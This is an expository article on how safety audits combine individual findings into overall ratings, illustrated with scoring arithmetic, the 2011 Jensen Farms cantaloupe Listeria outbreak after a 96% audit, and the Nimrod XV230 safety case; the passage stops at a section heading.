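# Overall ratings and individual findings in safety audits

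## How an audit turns findings into an overall rating

In a safety audit, someone other than the people who run a system or organisation examines it against stated criteria. Auditors examine refineries, aircraft maintenance, restaurant kitchens, the wiring of rented flats and, in the last few years, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Most audits produce a list of findings, which are specific observations such as a defect, a missing control or a breach of a rule. Most also produce an overall rating, which is a single score, grade, colour, certificate or verdict for the whole audit. The rating and the findings can conflict. A plant can earn an excellent rating even though its findings include a defect that could kill someone, or nobody recorded that defect.

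How an audit's findings become an overall rating depends partly on arithmetic, and partly on what the auditor agreed to look at, what happens after the visit, and who gets to read the result.

### From scope to closure

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current edition of an international standard, sets out the usual order of work. Someone sets the scope and criteria, and the auditors then collect and verify information, generate findings, draw conclusions, write and distribute a report, and follow up. ISO distinguishes between internal audits, customers' audits of their suppliers, and audits for certification or regulation. Auditors can therefore be colleagues of the people who run the operation being audited. Allford reports in *The process safety audit* that when the European Process Safety Centre surveyed its members, over half of the companies that replied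 (all large multinationals) relied solely on auditors from other sites of the same business.

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant orders an audit of its pressure equipment. The scope defines what the audit examines and against which criteria. It might cover the vessels, pipes and valves of one production unit, checked against the law and the company's own maintenance procedures. The criteria matter as much as the equipment, because a valve in the unit can go untested if they require only an up-to-date maintenance file. Allford complains that operators in the high-hazard industries tend to check whether a plant matches what they claim to do rather than what they ought to do.

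The auditors turn the criteria into a checklist and work through it using documents, observation and interviews. When an item falls short, they write a finding and give it a severity based on how much harm the defect could cause. British gas engineers use only two unsafe classes. They disconnect an appliance that is "immediately dangerous" and switch off one that is "at risk". Gas Safe Register, which registers the engineers, dropped the label "not to current standards" in 2016. *Further Investigation*, Peace's article on inspection codes, explains that it did so because an outdated installation is not necessarily unsafe and the extra label distracted from the real warnings.

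A rule then turns the findings into the overall rating, and the owner starts on the repairs. A finding stays open until closure, when someone has made the correction, verified that the defect is gone and recorded the evidence. Lamar University's *Job Aid*, a short guide to reviewing the audits of offshore operators, lists what an organisation needs for this, including a clear recommendation, a responsible person, a realistic date and independent verification. Verification is easy to leave out. The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Resolution of Safety Deficiencies* (2003) covered whether planned corrective actions had happened on schedule but expressly not whether they had corrected the problems, and a site can finish every planned action on time and still have the defect.

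Some industries use a safety case instead of a checklist. The operator argues in writing, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and a reviewer judges whether the argument holds. The overall rating is then given in words ("acceptably safe") rather than as a number.

One more label invites confusion. An assurance level states how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, which is a different thing from a grade for safety. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four such levels for audits of AI developers, and they point out that an auditor could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor. Their lowest level is typically a few weeks' work that leans heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At their highest level, auditors verify continuously and hunt for deliberate deception.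 (An AI safeguard can be either an AI system that people use to prevent harm, such as a scanner that looks for weapons, or a measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests.)

### Who reads which part

A maintenance engineer needs the details of each finding, such as which valve is faulty, what is wrong with it, what to do and by when. A board or senior manager wants a shorter summary. In its guidance on software audits, NASA asks for both. The high-level summary contains an overall evaluation, the major findings with their risks, and whether findings are open or closed. The detailed report adds the minor findings, the documents consulted and the techniques used. If auditors find something time-critical, they tell management immediately, outside the normal reporting cycle.

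Regulators and the people at risk sometimes receive the full report. Under the government's guidance *Electrical safety standards in the private and social rented sectors* (2025), landlords in England must give the full inspection report to existing tenants within 28 days of the inspection, to the local council within seven days of a request, and to whoever inspects the wiring next.

A buyer may read only the rating. A purchasing manager with four hundred suppliers cannot study four hundred lists of findings, but can write "at least 90%" into a contract and check it in a minute. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for statisticians who compare countries, says that single figures summarise a complicated reality for decision-makers, are easier to interpret than many separate indicators, and show progress over time. It also warns that a composite "may disguise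 serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction is not transparent. The OECD has since repeated that users easily and often misinterpret such indexes because they cannot see how they are made.

### Twenty items and one stuck valve

Take the chemical plant again, and give the checklist 20 items worth 5 points each. Nineteen are perfect. The twentieth is a relief valve, which should open when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high and let the contents out before the vessel bursts. This valve does not open, so it scores 0. The plant receives

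19 × 5 + 0 = 95 points out of 100, or 95%.

Under an averaging rule, good results on some items make up for bad results on others. Sites with serious defects have received high scores, including a cantaloupe packing plant that had scored 96% and was the source of a deadly outbreak.

With n equally weighted items, one total failure lowers an otherwise perfect score by 1/n, however lethal the failure is. The drop is five percentage points with 20 items, two with 50, and one with 100. The owner can therefore raise the score without fixing the valve. Adding 30 items that the plant is sure to pass, such as having signs in place and the visitor log up to date, raises the score from 95% to 98%. The same thing will happen without any cheating if the checklist gains a few sensible items every year.

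Heavier weights help only to a limited extent. If every other item is worth 5 points, the valve would need a weight of about 17 for its failure to lower the plant's rating to 85%, and about 41 to lower it to 70%. But whoever sets the weights does not know in advance which vital item will fail, so every vital item needs a heavy weight, which reduces each one's share of the total. With five items at 41 points and fifteen at 5, a plant with a failed valve loses 41 points out of 280 and still scores 85%.

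An audit can instead use a lowest-item rule, which gives the whole audit the score of its worst item, here 0%. Under an automatic-fail rule, one sufficiently severe finding is enough to fail an audit, so this plant fails regardless of the other 95 points. Two more plants show the differences between the rules more clearly. One has a single fault, a missing pipe label, an item that also scores 0. The other gets 4.5 out of 5 on every item.

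| Plant | Averaging | Lowest item | Automatic fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve stuck, 19 items perfect | 95% | 0% | Fail |
| Pipe label missing, 19 items perfect | 95% | 0% | Pass |
| Every item at 4.5 out of 5 | 90% | 90% | Pass |

Averaging the item scores gives the plant with the dead valve the same rating as the plant with the missing label, and a higher rating than the plant where everything works slightly less well than it should. Rating each plant by its lowest-scoring item gives the plant with the dead valve a low rating, but the plant with the missing label gets the same one. Only the automatic-fail rule separates the two, because it uses the auditor's judgement of how severe each problem is.

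### Why averaging misleads here

Adding up points assumes that strengths compensate for weaknesses. Builders of composite indicators call this compensability, and according to the OECD handbook, they should either correct for it or treat it as a real feature of what they are measuring. Sometimes strengths do compensate. For example, a site with poor signs and excellent training may well be about as safe as one with good signs and middling training. But good signs cannot make up for inadequate pressure relief.

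A little probability makes the point exact. Suppose a vessel survives a pressure surge only if four things go right: the pipe leading to the relief valve is clear, the valve opens, the valve is large enough, and the outlet pipe carries the contents somewhere safe. Write r₁ to r₄ for the chance that each goes right. If the four are independent, the vessel's chance of survival is their product:

R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄

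When every r is 0.99, the average is 0.99 and R is 0.96, so the average is an acceptable substitute for R. If the valve's reliability drops to 0.5, the average is still 0.87, but R falls to 0.49. If the valve's reliability is zero, the average is 0.74, but R is zero however much the other three improve.

Redundancy changes the calculation. If the vessel has a second valve of the same capacity, only one of them needs to open, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − s), where r and s are the two reliabilities. If one valve is dead and the other has a reliability of 0.99, that chance is still 0.99, because the working valve makes up for the dead one. So averaging is not always wrong, and an auditor should ask whether something else in the plant would do the job of any item that scored zero.

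### Two rules in use

Lamar University's guide comes with a spreadsheet that produces a percentage and a traffic-light colour. Above 85% is green, 70% to 85% is yellow, and anything lower is red. Green means that "most items appear to be in good practice", which can be true even if one item is very bad. The spreadsheet scores a review of a facility's past audits, as a clue to its safety culture, so a green rating doesn't describe the condition of the equipment. But if someone applied the same thresholds to the 20-item checklist, the plant would be rated green despite its stuck relief valve. It would still be green if a second item scored zero, since 18 out of 20 is 90%.

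British electrical inspectors can use the model Electrical Installation Condition Report in *Model Forms for Certification and Reporting* (2026), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), to rate an existing installation either satisfactory or unsatisfactory for continued service. The inspector gives each observation a code. C1 means danger present, C2 potentially dangerous, C3 improvement recommended, and FI further investigation advised. A single C1 or C2 makes the whole installation unsatisfactory, however many circuits passed. C3 and FI are advisory and don't affect the verdict. The form belongs to an amendment of the national wiring rules dated 15 April 2026, and the previous version of the rules lapses six months after that date, according to Electrical Safety First's *IET & BSI publish Amendment 4 (2026) to BS 7671:2018* (2026).

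The codes have legal consequences in rented homes. In England, a landlord whose report contains a C1 or C2 must complete the remedial work within 28 days, or sooner if the report specifies it. The landlord then has another 28 days to send the tenant and the council written confirmation from the qualified person who did the work. A landlord who breaches these duties risks a penalty of up to £40,000.

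### What an automatic-fail rule costs

When one severe finding decides the overall rating, people have a reason to argue about what counts as severe. A landlord has to pay to repair a worn fitting coded C2, but may leave it as it is if the inspector codes it C3. Averaged scores attract pressure too. Allford, drawing on work by Blewett and O'Keeffe, writes that audit scoring often attracts "more heat than light" because individual and site rewards depend on the outcome. An automatic-fail rule moves that pressure from the total score to the severity class.

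The FI code shows how much a finding's class can affect the overall rating. Peace finds that inspectors often use the code inappropriately, and gives the example of an insulation test with a result below 1 megohm. This reading plainly fails the standard, so it deserves a code that reflects its danger, but some inspectors write FI because they do not yet know the cause. Peace answers that the low reading is already a finding, and that tracing its cause is fault-finding, a separate job. Peace does not allege a bad motive, and the effect is the same without one. Under the 2026 form, an observation that might have been a C2 becomes advisory, and the installation can pass.

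Readers disagree about what the FI code does. Somerset Council tells landlords that a report containing an FI is always unsatisfactory, perhaps following an older version of the form. The government's guidance, which predates the 2026 form, still describes FI as "required without delay" and requires the landlord to have the investigation done within the same 28 days. A landlord can therefore have a satisfactory report and still have to arrange an investigation.

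An automatic fail also hides how much is wrong. A flat with one broken socket and a house with perished cable in every room both fail, so a housing manager who has money to rewire only one of them can't tell from the rating which to choose. This is a fair argument for keeping a percentage as well, as long as it is reported alongside the verdict and cannot change it.

### Four ways a defect disappears

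A better formula addresses only one of the ways the stuck relief valve can go unnoticed. In that case, the auditor has found the valve, scored it 0 and listed it, but the average is still 95%, so anyone who reads only the overall score will miss it. An automatic-fail rule fixes this, provided the valve's severity is classified honestly.

If the valve was outside the audit's scope, there is no finding to score, so no scoring rule can account for it. Such limits are common. An inspector using the IET form does not examine cables hidden in walls or under floors, or check equipment for product recalls, unless the client and inspector specifically agree otherwise. Most faults in the electricity supplier's intake equipment do not count towards the verdict either, although the inspector must tell the client about dangerous ones. The form has a section listing what the inspection left out, and a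 reader who skips it will assume that "satisfactory" covers the cables in the walls. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let organisations meet their commitments "in form but not in substance". They want every audit report to list its exclusions and the reason for each, including any refusal of access.

A defect can also stay open under a favourable conclusion. Suppose the auditor finds the valve and classes it as serious, but judges the plant acceptably safe because the manager has promised to repair it by June. After June, the conclusion depends on a repair that nobody has verified, but its wording is unchanged. An FI under a satisfactory electrical report is a milder example of the same problem. NASA includes the open or closed status of findings, with a projected closure date, in the summary itself. This is a decent defence because busy readers see the unfinished work on the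 same page as the conclusion.

Finally, someone can remove the defect from the version that readers see. This may happen informally, as when a valve that "does not open" in the engineer's copy becomes "due for attention" in the board's. Allford, citing earlier work by Sutton, lists softening bad news for senior managers as a sign of ineffective auditing, which is an early warning of a degraded safety culture.

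Findings may also be withheld from outsiders by design, and for good reason, because a precise account of a weakness in a security system is useful to an attacker. Under the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI developers, the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Outsiders would get a standardised summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The proposal does not list individual findings among the summary's contents. The auditor would attest that any summary the company publishes is fair, and disputes over redaction would go to arbitration. This would be a real check on the company, but outsiders would still have to rely on the auditor's judgement about which open findings a fair summary can omit.

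## The cantaloupe packing plant that scored 96%

Jensen Farms, a family business in Granada, Colorado, grew cantaloupes and packed them in its own plant. On 25 July 2011 an auditor spent about four hours there and gave the plant 96%, a "superior" rating. Six days later the first person fell ill in an outbreak that killed 33 people and that investigators traced to the farm's melons. The auditor had noted on the front page of his report that the plant washed its melons without any disinfectant, but took off no points for it.

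The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) gives the fullest account of the audits. To prepare it, congressional staff of both parties interviewed the farm's owners, its distributor, the auditors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US food regulator. Their accounts conflict in places, and Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* notes that none of them spoke under oath.

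### A new washing line

Primus Labs, one of the country's largest food safety auditors, subcontracted the farm's audits to Bio Food Safety. That firm's president, Jerry Walzel, audited the plant on 5 August 2010. He found several major and minor deficiencies and gave the plant a score of 95%, also rated "superior". At that time, the plant chilled its melons with cold, chlorinated water in a machine called a hydrocooler.

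After the audit, one of the two Jensen brothers who owned the farm told Walzel they wanted to improve their processes. According to the brothers, Walzel called the hydrocooler a potential "hotspot" because its water recirculated, and advised them to consider other equipment. Walzel told the congressional staff that he did not remember whether he had given any advice. An FDA official who had once been an auditor said that such advice was an inherent conflict of interest. The brothers also consulted an equipment broker, then bought a used potato-processing line, had it adapted for melons, and installed it in July 2011.

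The new line sprayed the melons with unchlorinated water that did not recirculate. Without the hydrocooler, the plant also no longer cooled the melons before putting them into cold storage. The FDA later criticised both omissions. The plant's audit score rose by one point in the year it gave up chlorine and pre-cooling.

### The outbreak

The harvest began on 26 July, the day after the audit, according to *Memorandum to the File on the Environmental Assessment* (Mogen, 2011), the FDA lead investigator's record. The farm shipped melons from 29 July to 10 September. Some carried *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that causes listeriosis, a serious infection. Listeriosis is most dangerous to old people, pregnant women, newborns and people with weak immune systems. Half of those who fell ill were 78 or older.

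The CDC's *2011 Outbreak of Listeria Infections Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms* (2012) gives the final official count of 147 infected people in 28 states, 33 deaths from listeriosis and one miscarriage. Ten other infected people died, but health officials did not attribute their deaths to listeriosis. The House report has lower figures, 146 cases and 30 deaths, because the staff finished it seven months earlier.

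FDA inspectors arrived unannounced on 10 September and took 39 samples from surfaces inside the plant. Thirteen contained strains from the outbreak, and so did melons from the cold store. Samples from the fields were all negative. In its *Environmental Assessment* (2011), the FDA concluded that the melons had probably become contaminated in the plant and that the bacteria had then multiplied in cold storage. It could only suggest how the bacteria had entered the plant. They might have come in small numbers on melons from the fields, on the second-hand equipment, or on a truck that carried discarded melons to a cattle operation and parked beside the plant.

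### How the plant lost only 4%

James Dilorio, the Bio Food Safety auditor who visited in July 2011, recorded three major deficiencies. Wood, which can harbour bacteria, covered the tables where workers unloaded and packed the melons. The hand-washing stations had no hot water. Doors stood open during operating hours, so pests could get in.

He also recorded three minor deficiencies: an open storage area, stickers in the wrong place on pest-control devices, and no records of corrective action after earlier audits. The missing records deserved more attention, because without them nobody could tell from the files whether the plant had fixed the 2010 defects. Five further "non-compliances" concerned procedure and paperwork. The plant had no written procedure for calibrating thermometers, no background checks on staff, no records of food security training, no inspection certificate for the device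 that stops dirty water flowing back into the supply, and no signed promises from employees to follow the farm's hygiene and safety policies.

Lawyers for the victims list the points deducted for some of these findings in Food Safety News' *The Primus Audit Failures and Victims' Allegations*. The plant lost 10 points for the lack of hot water, 4 for the open doors and 3 for the backflow item. The document is partisan, but its figures are consistent with the scoring table in the *Auditee Facility Audit Guidelines* (2004), an older Primus Labs guide for firms preparing for an audit. Each question in the guide is worth 15, 10, 5 or 3 points. A major deficiency, defined as one that creates a potential hazard to the product, reduces the score on a 15-point question to 5 and on a 5-point question to 1. A non-compliance reduces the score on any question to 0. Dilorio found three major deficiencies,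 but the plant's overall score was still in the top band, which starts at 95%.

The three known deductions add up to 17 points. A score that rounds to 96% means that the plant lost at most 4.5% of the points available, so the total must have been at least

17 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 378 points,

and probably a good deal more, because Dilorio made other deductions too. The lack of hot water for washing hands therefore lowered the score by less than three percentage points.

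The plant lost no points for its wash water. One checklist item covered antimicrobials, the chemicals such as chlorine that kill germs in wash water, and under it Dilorio wrote that the plant washed its melons with water only. But according to the victims' lawyers, the item's deductions all assumed that the plant was using an antimicrobial and concerned whether the concentration was correct. If the lawyers are right, a plant could lose points for using too little chlorine but not for using none.

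Deducting points for the wash water would have made little difference anyway. If Dilorio had scored it as a total failure on a 15-point question, the most valuable kind in the 2004 guide, the plant would have lost at most four percentage points, because at least 378 points were available. Its score would have been about 92%, which is rated "excellent" in the guide. The plant would have needed at least four such failures to fall below the 80% pass mark.

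Primus Labs also failed a plant for a single "egregious" non-compliance, whatever its score. The 2004 guide's examples include evidence of insects, rodents or birds in the product, and gross contamination of a surface that touches food. An auditor can see these things on a tour but can't see *Listeria* on a roller. The victims' lawyers argue that Dilorio should have failed the plant anyway, partly because the melons arrived in open wagons that pests could reach. That stretches the rule, at least as the 2004 guide words it, because an open wagon is not evidence that pests got in.

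### The floor and the machines in July and September

In *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*, Marler quotes Elizabeth Weise of *USA Today*, who compared Dilorio's answers with the FDA's findings. Marler is a lawyer for victims' families, but the wording comes from the audit and the FDA.

| Subject | Audit, 25 July | FDA, September |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: good condition, no standing water, easy to clean | 10 out of 10 | Water pooled near the packing equipment, and the floor was not easy to clean |
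| Floor drains: where they are needed | 5 out of 5 | Nobody could reach the trench drain to clean it properly |
| Equipment: design and condition allow effective cleaning | 10 out of 10 | Some parts appeared impossible to clean, with dirt and corrosion |

The standing water may not have been there in July. It came from the drain line of an old cooler, and the floor could have been dry if the plant was idle. Mogen's dates suggest that it was idle, or at least not yet packing that year's melons. Ryan Jensen told her that the audit took place a week before the harvest. That doesn't match her own date for the first day of picking, but on either account the audit came before picking began. The victims' lawyers allege that Primus Labs' own rules required Dilorio to stop the audit because packing hadn't started. Under the 2004 guide, it is "imperative" that the plant is running, and if it isn't,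 the auditor must end the visit or continue it as an "educational audit".

Some of the dirt on the machines must also have built up over nearly seven weeks of packing. But by the time the FDA team returned on 22 September, workers had dismantled the drier, thrown out its rollers and sanitised the whole line. All 19 of the team's new swabs from the plant were negative. Even after this cleaning, Mogen's photographs show residue on the roller bars and deep crevices where the bars met the machine.

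Seven weeks of packing cannot explain the crevices or the floor, which was unsealed concrete with a trench cut into it under the line. Dilorio described the spray bar and rollers on the front page of his report, so the machines were already in place on 25 July. The full marks for equipment are hard to defend even on his own evidence, because "no wood" was listed in the question as an example of good design, and he recorded wood on the packing tables as a major deficiency in the same audit. The full marks for drains are easier to accept, since the question was about their location and the FDA's complaint was about cleaning them.

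### Regulations and guidance

Walzel told the congressional staff why the plant had lost no points for its wash water. Under Primus Labs' policy, he said, auditors took off points only for practices inconsistent with FDA regulations, which are binding, and not for ignoring FDA guidance, which is advice. The FDA had no specific regulations on processing cantaloupes, only guidance, including a draft on melons from July 2009. A plant could therefore ignore the FDA's advice on washing melons without losing points. "Guidelines are opinions", Walzel said, and "regulations are law". He added that the FDA should have banned the sale of unsanitised cantaloupes.

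His account of the policy may be accurate for 2011, but it fits poorly with other evidence. The 2004 guide lists the FDA's guidance on fresh fruit and vegetables first among the documents its requirements are based on. Dilorio also marked the plant down for misplaced stickers and missing employee signatures, neither of which seems to be a matter of federal law.

Robert Stovicek, the president of Primus Labs, defended the audit on broader grounds. He told the staff that his company's job was to assess impartially whether a client met the industry's baseline standards. He said the company would be "a rogue element" if it tried to "pick winners and losers" by holding firms to higher standards, and that it lacked the expertise to decide which best practices to promote. Marler Blog's *The 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak* (2013), which argues the victims' case, quotes him telling reporters that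 Dilorio had done a "good job".

The staff answered that the guidance was the FDA's "best and most timely advice" on processing, and that the FDA believed the outbreak would probably not have happened if the farm had followed it. Stovicek has a point about auditors who make up their own standards, because nobody could compare their scores. But his defence doesn't fit the label "superior". If the audit measured only the baseline, 96% meant that the plant met nearly all of the minimum requirements, and few buyers would understand the word that way.

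The auditors could also say that nobody had expected this particular outbreak, since the FDA knew of no earlier listeriosis outbreak from a whole fruit or vegetable. But Marler Blog lists 15 earlier outbreaks from cantaloupes since 1985, most of them of salmonella. The role of the missing chlorine is less certain than the House report makes it seem. FDA officials told the staff that the missing chlorine and the equipment were the two probable causes, but the agency's published assessment of October 2011 does not list the missing chlorine among the likely factors.

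### Who chose the auditor

Large retailers required their growers to have third-party audits. One retailer gave Frontera Produce, the farm's distributor, a list of roughly ten acceptable auditors, and Jensen Farms picked Primus Labs from it. The farm was therefore the auditor's client, and Marler complains that firms pay the companies that audit them. Walzel had also worked for the farm as a consultant. Shortly before the 2011 audit, a Frontera executive visited to help the brothers prepare. She told the staff she had concentrated on their documents.

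Primus Labs carried out about 15,000 audits a year and reported pass rates of 98.1% in 2008, 97.5% in 2009 and 98.7% in 2010. At the 2010 rate, suppliers failed fewer than 200 audits a year. When almost every supplier passes, a buyer learns very little from a pass. The high pass rate doesn't prove that the auditors were lenient, because firms know the questions in advance and can prepare.

Buyers could have learned more from the list of deficiencies, but they seem to have made little use of it. Frontera's executives could not recall any buyer asking for repairs after a grower had passed. The brothers told the staff that the inspections and their own past record had left them with no concerns about the plant. Food Poisoning Bulletin's *After Listeria Outbreak Jensen Farms Owners Sue Auditor Primus* reports that the brothers later sued Primus Labs, claiming that they had relied on false information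 in the audit.

As with Jensen Farms, private auditors gave high ratings to a peanut processor and an egg producer shortly before major outbreaks in 2009 and 2010, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012).

### Food audits since the outbreak

Many large retailers reacted first, by starting to test cantaloupes for *Listeria* and salmonella. Primus Labs expected them to require auditors to take swabs inside food plants, since swabs can detect bacteria that an auditor on a tour would miss. Primus Labs revised its audit manual in November 2011, after victims had sued it. Marler Blog quotes a passage telling auditors to follow guidelines for a specific crop when they are stricter than the audit's own criteria. Under that wording, auditors would have had to take the FDA's advice on melons into account.

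The Food Safety Modernization Act, which President Obama signed in January 2011, required the FDA to set up an accreditation system and model standards for third-party auditors of imported food, but not for auditors of American farms like this one. Democrats on the House committee asked the FDA to oversee auditors more generally, and industry observers expected the import standards to influence domestic audits.

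Automatic-fail questions existed before the outbreak. They appear in the Primus Labs guide of 2004 and in an NSF audit form for mushroom farms that has entries from 2009. Under the NSF form, a farm fails if it lacks a documented food safety programme or a person in charge of it. Such questions are easy to answer, but a farm can have the right document and still run a dangerous washing line.

Auditors also still give scores and overall ratings. Food Safety News' *Auditor of Farm Behind Cantaloupe Outbreak Approved Shipper in Trader Joe's Outbreak* (2014) describes a later audit in which Primus Labs gave a farm called Ratto Bros. 95.91%, then raised the score to 99.32% after the farm corrected most of its deficiencies. Raising the score after repairs at least gives a farm a reason to make them. Primus Standard Audits' *GMP Packinghouse with HACCP Guidelines* (2021) still include a scoring system.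 Intertek SAI Global's *General Produce SQF Audit Report* (2025), on a Californian packhouse and warehouse, gives an overall rating of "Excellent" after 16 hours on site, four times as long as Dilorio spent at Jensen Farms, and the certificate ran until 29 June 2026. PrimusGFS's *PGFS Final Audit Report* (2025), on a plant with 675 workers, is 31 pages long, and its first page has side-by-side links to the plant's corrective actions and certificate.

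## The Nimrod aircraft's safety case and its open hazards

RAF Nimrod XV230, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. It listed a hazard from a duct that carried very hot air close to fuel, and that duct ignited the fire. The manufacturer had left the hazard open, and the ministry had then rated the risk "Tolerable".

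The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* says he worked for about 20 months and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. He published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concluded that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the accident.

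### What the safety case was for

Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. Those preparing a safety case had to identify, assess and reduce potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. XV230 had been in service since October 1969, so the task was to find flaws in an aircraft that was already flying, rather than to decide whether to approve a new design.

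BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of the work for the ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which was responsible for keeping the fleet airworthy. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave's review, the project team accepted BAE's work, did the third and last phase itself, and gave the fatal hazard its final rating. Haddon-Cave therefore overstated BAE's role in a later speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), when he said that the ministry had "entirely outsourced" the safety case to the manufacturer, which took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds.

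British safety practice allows some risk. A risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) when reducing it further would take money, time and trouble grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. An operator must fit a cheap shield that would keep leaking fuel off a hot pipe, for example, but need not redesign the aircraft to remove a remote risk. A risk is "tolerable" if it is ALARP and people will live with it in return for some benefit. An aircraft is "tolerably safe" if none of its risks is worse than tolerable. These judgements are worthless if the risks have been badly assessed.

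Engineers record each hazard in a hazard log, with its causes, its severity and any action taken. Under the Ministry of Defence's current guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, project teams should keep the log for the whole life of a system and use it as the main source of the safety case's arguments. They should update it after relevant incidents and design changes, or when they learn something new about a hazard. The log's entries correspond to the findings of an audit, and the safety case's conclusion corresponds to the overall rating.

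### Hazard H73

The cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them, according to a briefing from SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. It ran through the bottom of a compartment beside a fuel tank, where leaking fuel could collect. The fuel pipes nearby were crowded and twisted, with many couplings that could leak. Haddon-Cave reported that the hot pipes reached 400 degrees.

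Hawker Siddeley had fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace increased the danger in about 1979, when it connected another hot duct to supply extra air conditioning, and again in about 1989, when it installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, which meant fuel could overflow during refuelling.

BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the duct as H73. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so the share of hazards with at least one of these labels was at least 40% but less than 70%. Both figures are percentages of the number of hazards, so a trivial hazard counts as much as one that could destroy the aircraft. For many of the unfinished entries, BAE had offered only a vague recommendation that "further work" was needed.

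In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct of the same system burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call". The project team still had to "sentence" the outstanding risks, that is, decide how serious each was and whether to accept it. It sentenced H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave considered the risk plainly not tolerable and found that the team had no realistic basis for its decision.

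On the day of the accident, XV230 took on fuel from a TriStar tanker and turned towards its operational area. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar, declared an emergency and began to descend. They couldn't control the fire because they couldn't reach the compartment and it had no automatic fire suppression.

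Enemy forces nearby cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the military Board of Inquiry had to rely on photographs and recording equipment from the site. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He was less certain where the fuel came from, but thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source and a leaking coupling the next most likely. He rejected the coroner's different view about the fuel. The criticism of the safety case doesn't depend on which of them was right about the fuel, because the duct was the ignition source in all of Haddon-Cave's theories.

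### The handover meetings in 2004

BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings with the project team and QinetiQ in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave both of them the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off, and that it deliberately did not tell them how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. In his speech, he said the signing took place during "a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

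The customer's project team could have read BAE's reports instead of relying on the slides. Haddon-Cave criticises the team for not reading them carefully, which implies that a careful reader would have noticed the gaps. The team put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case, with too little supervision, and didn't follow its own safety management plan. It also never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

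QinetiQ, the independent adviser, never clarified its role. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions at the meetings. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. The approvals showed the manufacturer, the customer and the independent adviser in agreement, but only BAE, the manufacturer, had analysed the hazards, and its analysis was unfinished.

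Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists "PowerPoint engineering" among the parallels between the Nimrod and NASA's space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003. The presenter, not the slides, was responsible for leaving out the number of open hazards, but a summary makes such an omission easy to miss. The project team and QinetiQ had not read the material that would have exposed it.

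### Why nobody asked

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The fleet had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal.

Thirty good years are weaker evidence than they sound. Suppose that catastrophic fires of this kind happen at random, on average once every ten years across the fleet. The chance of seeing none in 30 years is then

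e^(−30/10) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05,

or about one in twenty. So the record makes a rate that high unlikely, but can't rule it out, and one such fire a decade would be a terrible rate for a small fleet. Besides, the record was not really 30 years long. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, and the RAF had used the aircraft much more heavily since the late 1990s. The aircraft were also getting older.

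Cost-cutting and reorganisation made matters worse. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the fleet. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004, to get ahead, "you had to be on top of your budget". The ministry had also dropped its full airworthiness audits and abolished the post of RAF chief engineer. In 1998 an internal team warned that falling resources and rising demands threatened safety standards on the Nimrod. Those who met to discuss its report dismissed the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

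The project team's leader, George Baber, told the review that he had felt "abandoned" after a reorganisation removed the tier of command above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the personal failures of Baber and his colleague Michael Eagles, but did not think they excused those failures. The dangerous modifications were all in place by about 1989, so the later cuts can explain why the project team missed the danger but not how it got into the aircraft.

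### What the organisations said

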